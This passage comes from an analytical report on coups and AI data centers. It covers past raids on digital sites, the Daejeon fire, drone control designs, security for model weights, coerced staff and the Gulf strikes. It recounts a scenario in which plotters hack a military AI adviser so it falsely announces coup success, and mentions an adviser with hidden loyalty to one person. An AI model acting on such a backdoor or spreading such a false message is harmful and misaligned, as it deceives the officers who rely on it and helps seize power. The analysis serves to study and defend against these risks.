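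Yoon was looking for evidence that elections had been rigged. The Korea Times' *Yoon's election fraud obsession sparks political turmoil* traces his suspicions to the 2020 parliamentary election, which his party's predecessor lost heavily. In a 2023 test, the intelligence service had broken into the commission's network and found that an attacker could alter the voter list and the results. The commission replied that a weakness in its systems didn't mean anyone had exploited it. Yoon said afterwards that investigators could not get warrants against the commission, so he had told his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to check its systems. The broadcaster SBS reported that a military commander had told troops to bring computer forensics tools.

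Even if the soldiers had copied everything, experts would have needed time to examine the data, and Yoon would then have had to persuade the country that they had found fraud. The data could hardly have helped him before the National Assembly voted to end martial law, which it did within two and a half hours of the declaration. More troops had gone to the election sites than to the Assembly, the one place where opponents could legally stop him. The extra 297 would have been more useful to him at the Assembly than in the election commission's lobby, though they might not have changed the vote, since lawmakers and citizens had barricaded the entrances.

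South Korean courts have since treated the raid as part of an insurrection. In January 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced former prime minister Han Duck-soo to 23 years in prison. According to JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years*, the court ruled that sending troops and police to take control of the National Assembly, the election commission and other institutions amounted to insurrection, given that the decree behind it was unconstitutional.

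On 19 February the trial court convicted Yoon of leading the insurrection and sentenced him to life imprisonment. It gave Kim 30 years. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains that the court looked beyond the declaration to how Yoon's side used force, including the attempt to control the election commission, the blockade of parliament and the attempted arrests of politicians. Both Yoon and the prosecutors appealed, and the case was still before the appeal court when that article appeared.

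### Guinea-Bissau, 2025

The break-in at Guinea-Bissau's electoral commission is the least documented of the five. The country voted for a president and parliament on 23 November 2025, and both President Embaló and his main rival, Fernando Dias da Costa, claimed victory. On 26 November armed men broke into the commission's office, and soldiers seized power the same day. The Associated Press (2025) reported on 2 December that the commission couldn't finalise the presidential result because the men had stolen the tally sheets. The commission did not identify the men.

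It also said that the men had taken the computers of 45 staff members and destroyed the server that stored the results. The Associated Press's report mentions only the tally sheets. Anyone who wanted to make the count impossible to finish had to remove both the sheets and the server, because officials could have added up the sheets again without the server, and the server might still have held the totals if only the sheets were lost.

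The raid achieved that, whoever was behind it, and the coup succeeded. The opposition also suspected that Embaló had arranged the coup himself. The new military ruler, General Horta Inta-a, had been army chief of staff, and most of the 28 members of the government he appointed were Embaló's allies. That fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it, since a general who had risen under Embaló might have appointed the same people anyway. Embaló left for the Republic of Congo.

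### Silence, records and running machines

The table sorts the five cases by what the armed men got, or tried to get, from the digital site.

| Case | Signal | Denial | Use | Prize | Coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile 1973 | None | None during the coup | None; junta scrapped the system | None | Succeeded |
| Turkey 2016 | None | Tried to cut rival channels; failed | Tried to keep TRT on the air; failed | None | Failed |
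| Myanmar 2021 | Warned telecom firms | Cut the internet for hours, then by order | Later blocking and phone surveillance | None | Succeeded |
| South Korea 2024 | None intended | Brief control of the commission | Looked for evidence of fraud | None | Failed |
| Guinea-Bissau 2025 | None | Stopped the count | None known | None | Succeeded |

In four of the five cases, the men came to silence people or control records. Turkish and Burmese soldiers wanted to stop the public from getting news or organising. South Korean soldiers wanted election records, as did the men in Bissau, who took or destroyed them. In Chile, soldiers found the room after the fighting and had no clear purpose there. Nobody in any of the five cases tried to use the machines' processing power during the coup.

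Two of the cases complicate this pattern. At Türksat the soldiers wanted the system to carry one channel and drop the rest, so they had to keep it running under their control. This was much harder than destroying it, because it took knowledge that the fourteen soldiers didn't have and the staff would not share. When the attempt failed, the plotters resorted to bombs to shut the system down, but the spare equipment prevented that too.

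Myanmar's junta is the stronger counter-example, because it traced its opponents' phones, intercepted calls and filtered the web for years. But the soldiers who cut the cables contributed little to this directly. The army had arranged the surveillance equipment through a civilian ministry before the coup, and it got websites blocked by giving orders to companies that still had their engineers and passwords. In the opening hours, soldiers in the server rooms could only shut services down. The more sophisticated uses depended on people who stayed in their jobs, partly because the soldiers had intimidated them.

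South Korea's case is harder to classify. Reading a server's records is a way of using it, and Yoon hoped the records would justify what he had done. But the soldiers had no interest in operating the election system, and a full copy of the disks would have served them as well as holding the building. An AI data center is different, because running models on a large scale requires the chips as well as the files.

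There is also no sign that plotters raided these places for money. The machines were worth little compared with a central bank's reserves. Plotters rarely used the raids to send a signal, either. The raids in Myanmar did frighten telecom firms, but undecided officers would have learned more from the arrest of the country's leaders than from a few cut cables.

### Limits of the comparison

These cases were selected only because armed men raided a digital site in each, so they can't show how often plotters do this or whether it helps. Three of the five coups succeeded, which is close to the usual rate of about one half, and in Chile the soldiers reached the room only after the coup had succeeded. Measuring the effect would require comparing coups with and without such raids, but the standard lists of coups don't record the raids.

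Such raids seem uncommon even in recent years. Of the eleven coups that succeeded between August 2020 and November 2025, only those in Myanmar and Guinea-Bissau appear in this section. Reporters may have missed some raids, since a few soldiers in a server room are easy to overlook during an attack on a palace. News reports of Niger's failed coup of August 2026 don't describe a sixth case.

These five cases are not a random sample, and even a random sample of five would be too small to show how often raids on digital sites aim to use the computers' processing power. If a share *s* of all such raids had that aim, the chance of seeing none in five independent cases would be (1 − *s*)⁵, which stays above 5% until *s* reaches about 45%. Finding none in five is therefore compatible with almost half of such raids having that aim.

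A more serious difficulty is that these machines were of little use to plotters who wanted to run them. Cybersyn could display hand-drawn slides about factory output, a voter-list server stores names, and even at Türksat the most useful thing soldiers could do with the equipment was relay a television channel. Plotters' lack of interest in running such computers is weak evidence about how they would treat machines that could read intercepted messages, write orders or direct drones.

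## What control of AI computing would give plotters

A data center could matter during a coup if the state uses it to keep records and make payments, watch people, advise soldiers, or steer drones or robots. Governments already depend on data centers for records and payments, but most fears about robot forces are about the future. In September 2025, an accidental fire shut down South Korea's main government data center and showed the effects of losing records and payments.

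### Records and payments: the Daejeon fire

The fire began at about 8:20 p.m. on Friday 26 September, when a battery exploded at the Daejeon headquarters of the National Information Resources Service, which runs computers for ministries and local governments. Lee (2025) reported in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* that the fire destroyed 96 systems and that officials switched off another 551 to protect them from the heat. Of these 647 systems, 436 served the public and 211 were internal government networks, according to The Korea Times' *Citizens brace for prolonged disruptions after blaze knocks out gov't data center* (2025).

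By Saturday morning people could not use their mobile identity cards or the post office's online services. The Independent's *South Korea scrambles to restore services after massive fire* reports that several ministries lost their internal email and officials in Daejeon and the nearby administrative city of Sejong could not reach the government intranet. The emergency rescue service lost its system for locating callers. Banks that check customers against government records had trouble opening accounts, and some customers of the postal bank could not transfer money.

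Yet the chain of command kept working. The prime minister spoke at a televised emergency meeting, and on Sunday President Lee Jae Myung ordered ministries to speed up the repairs. Civil servants switched to private messaging apps, and agencies handled applications on paper. Border officers entered visitors' addresses by hand until 29 September, according to *Korea’s E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Justice. Some services run from the other two national centers, in Gwangju and Daegu, continued. None of these accounts describes police or soldiers who could not receive orders. Plotters who had burned the building down would have inconvenienced millions of people, but the president could still have given his generals orders by telephone.

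The outage lasted much longer than a coup. At 4 p.m. on Monday, almost 68 hours after the fire began, only 73 of the 647 services were running. They reportedly included the main citizens' portal and the postal bank, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire spotlights need for battery safety, disaster recovery* (2025). The government later raised its count of affected systems to 709, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. Engineers needed 21 days to restore half of them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. They restored the last three on 29 December, and the government announced the full recovery the next day, 95 days after the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

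Most of that damage would fall on whoever governed afterwards, so successful plotters would inherit the costs, the missing files and the queues at post offices. About 125,000 officials used a shared drive that had no backup, and the fire erased some 858 terabytes of their work. An interior ministry official believed that the final versions of government reports survived in another system, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. The data center's first estimate of the damage was 59.7 billion won. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that state auditors later put it at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million, including social costs.

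The audit also shows how little force it takes to disable such a data center. Five months before the fire, an official turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone. Yet the center let in battery workers without checking whether their firms were licensed, and the workers started the fire by not cutting the power before they began. A few saboteurs posing as contractors could have done the same damage on purpose.

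Daejeon was close to a worst case because so few of its systems had a working copy elsewhere. According to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, the site's disaster-recovery rate for servers was 4.3%, and none of the 96 destroyed systems had such protection. In October 2026 the government announced that it would run its 76 most important systems at two sites each to restore them within an hour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. If the plan works, plotters who wanted to stop these systems would have to hit two places at nearly the same time.

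Plotters who wanted to read government records could hack into them without seizing a data center. In a simulated attack, South Korean auditors and friendly hackers broke into all seven public systems they tested. One let them look up the registration numbers of about 50 million people, almost the whole population, and another exposed the data of 10 million members within 20 minutes. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hackers breach all tested public-sector systems in Korean audit board's simulated cyberattack* (2026) says that the agencies have since fixed the weaknesses. Plotters who meant to arrest people on the first night of a coup would want a list of home addresses before that night began.

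### Watching people

Phone surveillance of the kind Myanmar's junta ran after its 2021 coup produces far more material than officers can read. AI models can already sort and summarise text, so they could do much of the reading.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, points out that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers fully, for instance to watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively. The paper mostly describes a ruler who does this over months or years on the way to a self-coup, which gives surveillance plenty of time to produce results.

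During the coup, plotters would most want to know which undecided commanders were close to joining. Calling all hundred commanders in the earlier example would take almost 17 hours. If software could read the commanders' messages and pick out the ten most worth calling, the calls would take an hour and forty minutes. A government with the same software could identify those ten first. But the messages come from telecom networks, so the software couldn't do this in a data center that wasn't connected to them.

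### The adviser that reports victory

The closest thing to a shared military adviser in 2026 is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that opened in December 2025 and offers models from several companies. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, Google's Gemini came first, xAI's Grok joined second, and the Pentagon announced in February that it would add OpenAI's ChatGPT. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT went live on 31 August for work with controlled unclassified information.

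The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has spread quickly. About 3 million people could use it, according to Executive Gov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By July, 1.7 million people had used it, and they had more than 100,000 custom AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In September, more than 2 million people used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

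In the first months, users praised the US military's AI chatbot mainly for help with memos, slides and award paperwork. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members doubted it could do much more. If the chatbot failed for two days, paperwork would pile up, but units could still move and fight. The Pentagon plans to extend it to more highly classified work, which could make it more important to commanders.

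Forethought imagines a military that relies on such systems for strategic advice. Several companies supply advisers, but most personnel use the best one. Some senior officers come to believe that the civilian government is about to compromise national security. A few who have clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools break into the adviser and have it tell everyone simultaneously that the coup has broad military support and is a fait accompli. A small group then secures the main government buildings and sets up an interim government, and the rest of the military offers no serious resistance.

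This is what Singh calls "making a fact", done through the adviser instead of a television station. The adviser has some advantages: it reaches officers at work, they may have trusted it for years, and it can answer their follow-up questions. Its disadvantage is that its messages are private, so an officer has only the adviser's word that his colleagues are reading the same thing, whereas everyone knows that a broadcast is public.

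He also has to believe that the message is genuine. Let *q* be the chance of success he gave the plotters before he read it, and *h* the chance, in his view, that somebody has hacked the adviser. Suppose that a hacked adviser always announces victory, and that an honest one does so only when the plotters really are going to win. After reading the announcement, he should put their chance of success at

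$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,h}.$$

The commander from the earlier example joins only if he gives the plotters a better than 75% chance of success. If he starts at 60%, the announcement persuades him as long as he thinks a hack less than 50% likely. If he starts at 25%, it persuades him only if he thinks a hack less than about 11% likely. The trick therefore works best on officers who were already wavering, and it works badly in an army that expects hacking. BGR reports that some officials already worry about false answers and data leaks on GenAI.mil.

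The hackers in the scenario need access to the adviser, which soldiers in the machine hall would not give them, so they never enter a data center. A raid could ruin the plan by alerting the engineers, who could take the service offline before most officers had read the message. Forethought also describes a version in which the adviser has a hidden loyalty to one person, who could use it without breaking in anywhere. The data center would matter later if the government recovered the adviser and began to send out corrections. Plotters would then want to shut it down, and cutting the power might be enough.

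GenAI.mil offers some protection because it includes models from more than one company. An officer who doubts one company's model can put the same question to another, and if the second answer doesn't mention a successful coup, he will probably phone someone to check. But all the models are reached through one platform, so a hacker who controlled it might be able to change every answer.

### Drones and robots

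Drones helped defeat a coup attempt in Niamey in August 2026, though news reports do not say that AI was flying them. In 2025 Forethought judged that military AI systems were not yet autonomous or common enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them, and that human operators were still responsible for keeping their use legal.

Forethought forecasts that militaries under pressure from rivals will deploy robots and drones that fully replace soldiers. Plotters would then no longer need to persuade human troops. They would not need to control the whole force either, since a few battalions have been enough in the past when other units did not intervene. If one AI company's systems had designed most of the machines and reused the same software, the machines would share the same weaknesses, and hackers might take over many of them at once.

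Whether any of this makes a data center worth seizing depends on where the software runs. A drone dodging obstacles has to react in a fraction of a second, and an enemy can jam its radio link, so designers have good reason to run steering and target recognition on a chip inside the drone. Assigning targets to five hundred drones, or comparing video from all of them, is less urgent and needs more computing, so a distant data center could do it. The table shows what plotters could achieve under three designs.

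| Design | If plotters shut the data center down | If plotters control its software |
|---|---|---|
| The drone carries its own model and gets its orders before launch | It finishes its mission | They can change its orders only when it next connects |
| The drone carries its own model, but the center assigns targets | It waits, returns to base or follows its last order | They can redirect it, if it accepts their orders |
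| The center steers the drone throughout | It lands, circles or crashes | They can redirect the whole force, if it accepts their orders |

If drones run on onboard software, plotters would gain almost nothing by raiding a data center on the night of the coup. Tampering with a software update months earlier would serve them better. If the drones depend on a data center for control, that data center is as important as a barracks. A government may still prefer central control because it stops a rogue colonel from using his drones on his own authority, but this concentrates the risk in one building.

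### What 100 megawatts could run

Plotters who captured a large AI site intact, with the power on, would control tens of thousands of chips. A site that draws 100 megawatts holds roughly 70,000, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other overhead. The model with 400 billion weights from the first section takes up 800 gigabytes, so two eight-chip servers can hold one copy with room left for working data.

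A copy's speed depends mainly on how fast its chips can read memory. Models write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. The chips must read all the weights once for each new token, but the same pass can add a token to many other conversations. Each of the sixteen chips holds 50 gigabytes of weights. Nvidia's H100, a common chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, has a published memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second, so one pass takes about 15 milliseconds. That would allow 67 tokens per second in each conversation. Halving this to about 33 leaves time for the rest of the work.

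| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW | about 70,000 |
| Copies of the model | 70,000 ÷ 16 | about 4,400 |
| Conversations at once | 64 per copy | about 280,000 |
| Tokens per second | 30 per conversation | about 8.4 million |

The halving and the 64 conversations per copy are assumptions, and the true figures could be several times higher or lower. Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token and run much faster. Forethought forecasts a far larger number for 2030, when it says AI companies could run millions or billions of copies with human-level ability if the systems become as efficient as the human brain.

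Even the cautious estimate is a lot of reading. If 50 million people each send 40 messages a day of 30 tokens each, they produce 60 billion tokens. The site could get through them in about two hours. (Models read faster than they write, so the true time would probably be shorter.)

But plotters in the middle of a coup would mainly want to read the messages of perhaps 10,000 officers and officials, not the whole country's. At the same rate per person, this group sends 12 million tokens a day, which one copy of the model could read in an hour and three-quarters. That copy needs sixteen chips and about 22 kilowatts, roughly what ten electric kettles use. Plotters could rent that much computing weeks beforehand, without sending soldiers to a data center.

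To use the large site after seizing it, the plotters would also need model weights, credentials and tested software. They could bring the weights with them, because some developers publish the weights of capable models. Copying 800 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about eleven minutes. The people who hold credentials that the machines accept may refuse to hand them over. The software would have to connect the model to intercepted messages, army radios or drones.

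The Daejeon fire gives a rough idea of how long such work takes. Three days after the fire, the government planned to rebuild the 96 destroyed systems at its Daegu site, allowing two weeks to obtain the equipment and two more to build the systems. It had legal authority, willing staff and a working site. Plotters with intact machines and a single purpose might be quicker, but their staff would be reluctant and troops loyal to the government would be approaching, so even one week would be too long. If they had written and tested their software beforehand, they would have needed other computers to do it, and they could keep using those for a small job.

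In the first two days, plotters would benefit most from an AI service that is already running. If an accomplice operates a model that already processes the army's reports or assigns targets to its drones, it could be useful to them within minutes. Seventy thousand idle chips would become useful some weeks later, once the plotters were governing the country.

### When a site becomes a first-hour target

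Plotters with one spare infantry company have to weigh sending it to the data center against sending it to the palace. By the earlier estimates, about 84% of coup attempts succeed when the leader is captured, compared with 25% when he is not. If sending the company to the palace raises the chance of capturing him by 20 percentage points, it adds about 12 points to the chance of success. That figure is probably too high, but seizing the data center should add more than that to be the better choice.

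For a raid on a data center, let *r* be the chance that the soldiers put the site out of action, *c* the chance that another site takes over in time, and *D* the rise in the plotters' chance of success if the government really loses the service. The raid adds

$$r \times (1-c) \times D.$$

For the systems in Daejeon, *c* was low, but *D* was probably close to zero because the president could still give orders. *D* would also be small for GenAI.mil as long as soldiers mostly use it for paperwork. Suppose instead that a government relies on a loyal drone force under central control, with *D* at 50 points and *r* at 0.8. If a second site takes over nine times out of ten, the raid adds 4 points, and the company would add more at the palace. If a second site takes over only one time in ten, the raid adds 36 points, three times as much as the palace.

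Copies abroad would give the plotters even less reason for a raid, since their soldiers could not reach them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centers across democratic countries to keep power from becoming too concentrated, which would also protect against raids. Foreign copies help less if the plotters can cut the country's connections to other countries.

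Plotters would have reason to seize a data center in the first hour of a coup if loyal forces, or officers still choosing a side, could not manage without it for even a few hours and no other site could replace it in that time. This also assumes that the plotters could not get the same result by hacking the service or cutting its power, either of which takes fewer people than occupying the building. If they wanted to use the service themselves, they would need an operator on their side and software that already works. The Daejeon data center had no replacement ready in 2025, but the South Korean government could command its forces without it. A country would come much closer to meeting all these conditions if it bought its drones from one supplier and required every drone to get permission to fire from one control center.

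## Whether holding the building gives control of the machines

Soldiers who occupy a data center can quickly stop its machines, but they usually can't run new work on them, because the engineers who assign that work are elsewhere and may be able to lock the soldiers out. Plotters who captured a drone control center might therefore be able to ground the drones but not command them.

### Four levels of control

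Control of a data center has four levels: the site, the staff, remote administration, and the model weights and data. Plotters can hold the site while the government, or a company abroad, keeps control of the other three.

| Level | What its holder can do | What he can't do with it alone | Who could overrule him from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Stop the machines, disconnect them, keep others out | Log in, change the work, read encrypted files | The operator, by locking the machines or moving the work elsewhere |
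| Staff | Keep the equipment running and use the access the staff have | Use credentials the staff never had | The operator, by cancelling the staff's access |
| Remote administration | Start, stop and assign machines; grant and withdraw access | Reach machines that soldiers have disconnected; read data if a customer holds the key | Whoever holds the site, and the customer with the key |
| Weights and data | Run the model on any suitable chips; read the records | Serve many users without a large site | Almost nobody, once a readable copy has left |

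In normal business, companies divide control of a data center and its machines. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the American standards agency NIST, divides responsibility for security among the data center's operator, the tenants who rent its machines and the model's owner. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, the draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power supply and the personnel to a related project, so a company could follow the draft fully and still have no plan for soldiers trying to enter the site.

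*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including "armed break-in" and "military takeover", and sets five security levels according to the strength of attacker each should withstand. But its analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign government stealing weights in secret, whereas a coup is open and domestic. RAND warns that weights will be significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have used state power on their own soil. The experts it consulted also gave widely varying answers about physical attacks. A high security level is therefore weak evidence of how a site would fare against the country's own army.

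### Locks on the weights and the chips

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how a company could reach Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's levels. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is a first draft of a standard intended for AI companies to be able to meet by 2028 or 2029, so it describes a goal, not current practice.

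The operator's basic protection is to encrypt the weights, which makes the drives useless to anyone without the key. Before a chip receives anything sensitive, it must send a signed message showing that it is genuine and running approved software, a check called remote attestation. The chip then decrypts the data internally, where the rest of the server can't read it, and may erase the data if it detects tampering. If the company keeps the master key in another country, soldiers who seize the drives can't read them.

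Today's chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and that makers of commercial chips don't promise protection against physical attack. A well-equipped laboratory might eventually extract something from a captured chip. But plotters have only days, so this weakness should matter less in a coup than it does to a company guarding against foreign spies.

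The draft also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the rooms where the weights are in use. Each operator chooses its own limit. If an operator set the limit so that copying out the 800-gigabyte model from earlier would take 90 days, plotters could copy about 27 gigabytes, or 3% of the file, during a three-day coup. Without a limit, they could copy all of it in minutes.

Plotters who bring a published model don't need the company's, so the operator also has to restrict what the captured chips can run. Under the draft standard, chips that handle protected weights refuse any code without a valid signature. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites with fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. RAND says these limits make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.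 In a coup, the small number of connections could leave the owner with fewer ways to reach the machines once soldiers held the building.

### Why stopping a service is easier than using it

Plotters can stop a service by breaking any one thing it depends on, but they need all four levels at once to use it. If they had an independent 70% chance of gaining each level, they would have a more than 99% chance of gaining at least one, but only a 24% chance of gaining all four.

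A second site makes denial harder, because the operator can move the work there, which is called failover. Security against theft can hinder failover. Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network links between the protected rooms at different sites, and want large transfers made on encrypted drives. An operator following their draft would have to deliver a copy of the model to the second site before the coup began.

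The 24% figure is also too low if the soldiers can frighten the staff, because the levels are then no longer independent. Soldiers who seize a site usually capture the staff inside it too.

### Coerced staff

At Türksat in 2016, the staff misled the soldiers about which channels were still on the air, but one frightened engineer might have given them what they wanted. By threatening staff, plotters can get both technical knowledge and working passwords, and a login made at gunpoint looks like any other. RAND counts extortion among the ways to steal model weights, and its experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

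RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the know-how behind AI systems is partly in people's heads, as well as in code, documents and conversations. Some of it is therefore harder to seize, because the staff whom plotters detain may be able to replace a power supply but may never have operated the model.

Companies commonly guard against insiders by requiring several people to approve an action. Under the draft standard, two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and one of them must be a specially vetted custodian. Two authorised people must also be present in the protected rooms at all times. This approach works well against a single disloyal employee, but less well against soldiers who have captured a whole shift.

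If eight people on a shift have the necessary rights, and each independently has a 30% chance of giving in to threats, the soldiers would have a 94% chance of finding at least one person to help them and a 74% chance of finding at least two. Requiring two people's approval would therefore lower the soldiers' chance of getting the help they need by only about a fifth. In reality, fear and courage both spread among the staff, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

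Putting one of the approvers in another country would help much more, because soldiers could threaten everyone in the building and still lack an approval. This works only if the remote approver knows that something is wrong, but a coup is usually in the news within hours, and the operator can then cancel the whole shift's credentials. The remote approver may still give in if the soldiers threaten his colleagues. A company that refuses to help plotters may be endangering employees it can't protect.

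Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to keep out the strongest attackers, and suggest that companies may need help from the government. That help might keep out foreign spies, but it is less useful in a coup, because some of the officials who did the vetting may be among the plotters.

### Nuclear weapons during coups

Governments have worried for much longer about who would control nuclear weapons in a coup. In April 1961, retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. France had a nuclear device ready at its test site in the Algerian Sahara, and its scientists detonated it on 25 April, as the revolt was collapsing. Historians disagree about whether Paris hurried the test to keep the device from the rebels. If it did, the government used up the device to prevent its capture, much as an operator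 might erase the model weights at a data center it was about to lose.

The Soviet plotters of August 1991 came closer to holding the credentials. Three briefcases could transmit permission for a nuclear launch. The plotters cut off President Gorbachev and his briefcase at his holiday home in Crimea. Defence minister Dmitry Yazov, one of the plotters, had another, and the chief of the general staff had the third. But officers further down still had to send the orders and launch the missiles, and they might have refused. The plotters also had no use for a nuclear strike in a struggle over who governed Moscow.

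The Turkish air base at Incirlik is more like a foreign-owned data center. Analysts estimate that the United States kept about fifty nuclear bombs there in 2016. During the coup attempt that July, tanker planes from the base refuelled the rebels' jets. The Turkish government arrested the base's Turkish commander and cut off its outside electricity for nearly a week, so the Americans relied on generators. Although Turkey controlled the surroundings and the power, American troops guarded the bombs and the US government held the codes.

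Those codes open permissive action links, which are coded locks built into warheads. Nobody can arm a warhead without the right code, which a higher command releases. The United States began installing the locks in the early 1960s, partly because it kept weapons on allied bases where local troops might seize them or a commander might use one without orders. Some later versions disable the warhead after too many wrong codes. The locks protect against unauthorised use, but they can't stop someone from stealing or damaging a warhead.

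A nuclear warhead can deter enemies while it stays locked for decades, but a data center is useful only while it runs, so its machines need access to the keys every day. Locking the machines stops the owner's own services. If plotters only want to deprive the government of those services, they succeed when the operator locks the machines.

Operators can compromise by issuing permission that expires unless it is regularly renewed from outside the site. This is a form of remote revocation, because the operator can lock the machines by not renewing. If soldiers disconnect a site, its machines keep running until the permission expires, which takes half the renewal period on average. Daily renewal would give the occupiers about twelve hours, enough for much of a coup. Hourly renewal would give them about half an hour, but an ordinary network failure longer than an hour could also shut down the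 service. The operator has to choose the renewal period before it knows whether a coup will happen.

### A company abroad as referee

If a foreign cloud company holds the credentials, both sides in a coup may send it orders, each claiming to be the government, and the company would have to decide which side to cut off. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia, an American national laboratory, compare AI to combat aircraft, because a country that can't build its own depends on a supplier who can cut it off.

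The company's home government could influence the decision through export rules. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that a deal between the United States and the United Arab Emirates would allow imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, though the security measures were still being developed at the time. It also argues that a short-lived American rule of January 2025, which capped chip exports to most countries, showed that Washington was willing and able to control access to AI computing. But an export ban mainly stops future deliveries, and chips already in the building keep working unless somebody can lock them remotely.

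Banks have already had to choose between rival claimants. Within days of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the new rulers tried to withdraw about $1 billion that the country held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The bank delayed the transfer, and the US government then froze the money. Rival leaders also claimed Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England. In December 2021, almost three years into that dispute, the UK Supreme Court ruled that British courts had to follow the British government's view of who was Venezuela's president.

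A cloud company would probably look to its home government for guidance too, but the answer could come far too late. The United States took more than two months to formally call the July 2023 takeover in Niger a coup. A bank can wait because the money stays where it is, but a cloud company would still be running a service for somebody while it waited.

Suppose the company freezes all administrators' accounts but leaves its services on. If one of those services directs drones for loyal commanders, this helps the government, unless the plotters have captured the commanders and their passwords, in which case it helps the plotters. Shutting everything down hurts whichever side depends more on the services. The company can't stay neutral, but it can choose the option it will find easiest to defend afterwards.

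The company may not be free to choose, either. Telenor obeyed Myanmar's junta partly to protect its employees. An operator that kept its keys abroad could refuse an order that its local technicians had no power to carry out. That would protect the machines, but the soldiers could still punish the technicians.

### The strikes on the Gulf's data centers

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The research firm Uptime Institute called the attack the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

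Amazon divides each region into at least three zones, which are separate groups of data centers within 100 kilometers of one another, so that one zone can take over if another fails. Iranian strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments. Mike Chapple, an IT professor, says in *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (Associated Press, 2026) that Amazon can easily cope with losing one data center, but that losing several in one zone may leave too little capacity for all the work. The sites had guards, fences, cameras and alarms to keep out intruders, but these could not stop missiles.

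The damage lasted far longer than a coup usually does. In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report, lists more than 130 services still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, with five restored at each.

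The Emirates normally have strict rules about keeping data in the country, but they let some organisations move theirs abroad. A government could do the same in a coup only if its officials still had the authority to approve the move and the time to carry it out. Customers with a working copy abroad could switch to it much faster than others could restore a backup.

Iran used the attacks to put pressure on its enemies. Its Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the US military. It also threatened a planned $30 billion AI site in the Emirates, although Help Net Security reports that it did not carry out that attack. Iran had no prospect of governing the Emirates, so it lost nothing by ruining the buildings. Coup plotters would inherit any damage, so they have more reason to occupy a site, or to switch it off and turn it back on after winning.

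Seizing a site takes more people than striking it, and they have to stay, but it gives them hostages, something to bargain with and a chance to use the machines later. At Türksat, the plotters turned to bombing only after they had failed to take control of the broadcasts. The Gulf strikes are good evidence that attackers can cause long outages, but little evidence about whether occupiers could run a captured site.

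Military writers have also begun to discuss capturing data centers. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College call data centers "key terrain", the military term for ground that gives an advantage to whoever holds it. They suggest that China might try to seize AI sites in southern Taiwan and keep them intact during an invasion, and that Russia might attack or seize sites in northern Europe. The article gives their own views, not official policy, and is about wars between countries.

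Their advice to commanders could still affect coups. They want armed forces to plan how to use and defend data centers in a war. If armies follow the advice, more officers will know where the nearest large data center is, what depends on it and how many soldiers it takes to hold it.

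## Whether wealth from computing would tempt plotters

Wealth from computing could make a government more valuable to whoever takes it over, even if soldiers never enter a data center. Nobody has measured whether this wealth affects coups. The closest evidence is about oil, so applying it to computing is an analogy.

### What a richer prize does to the odds

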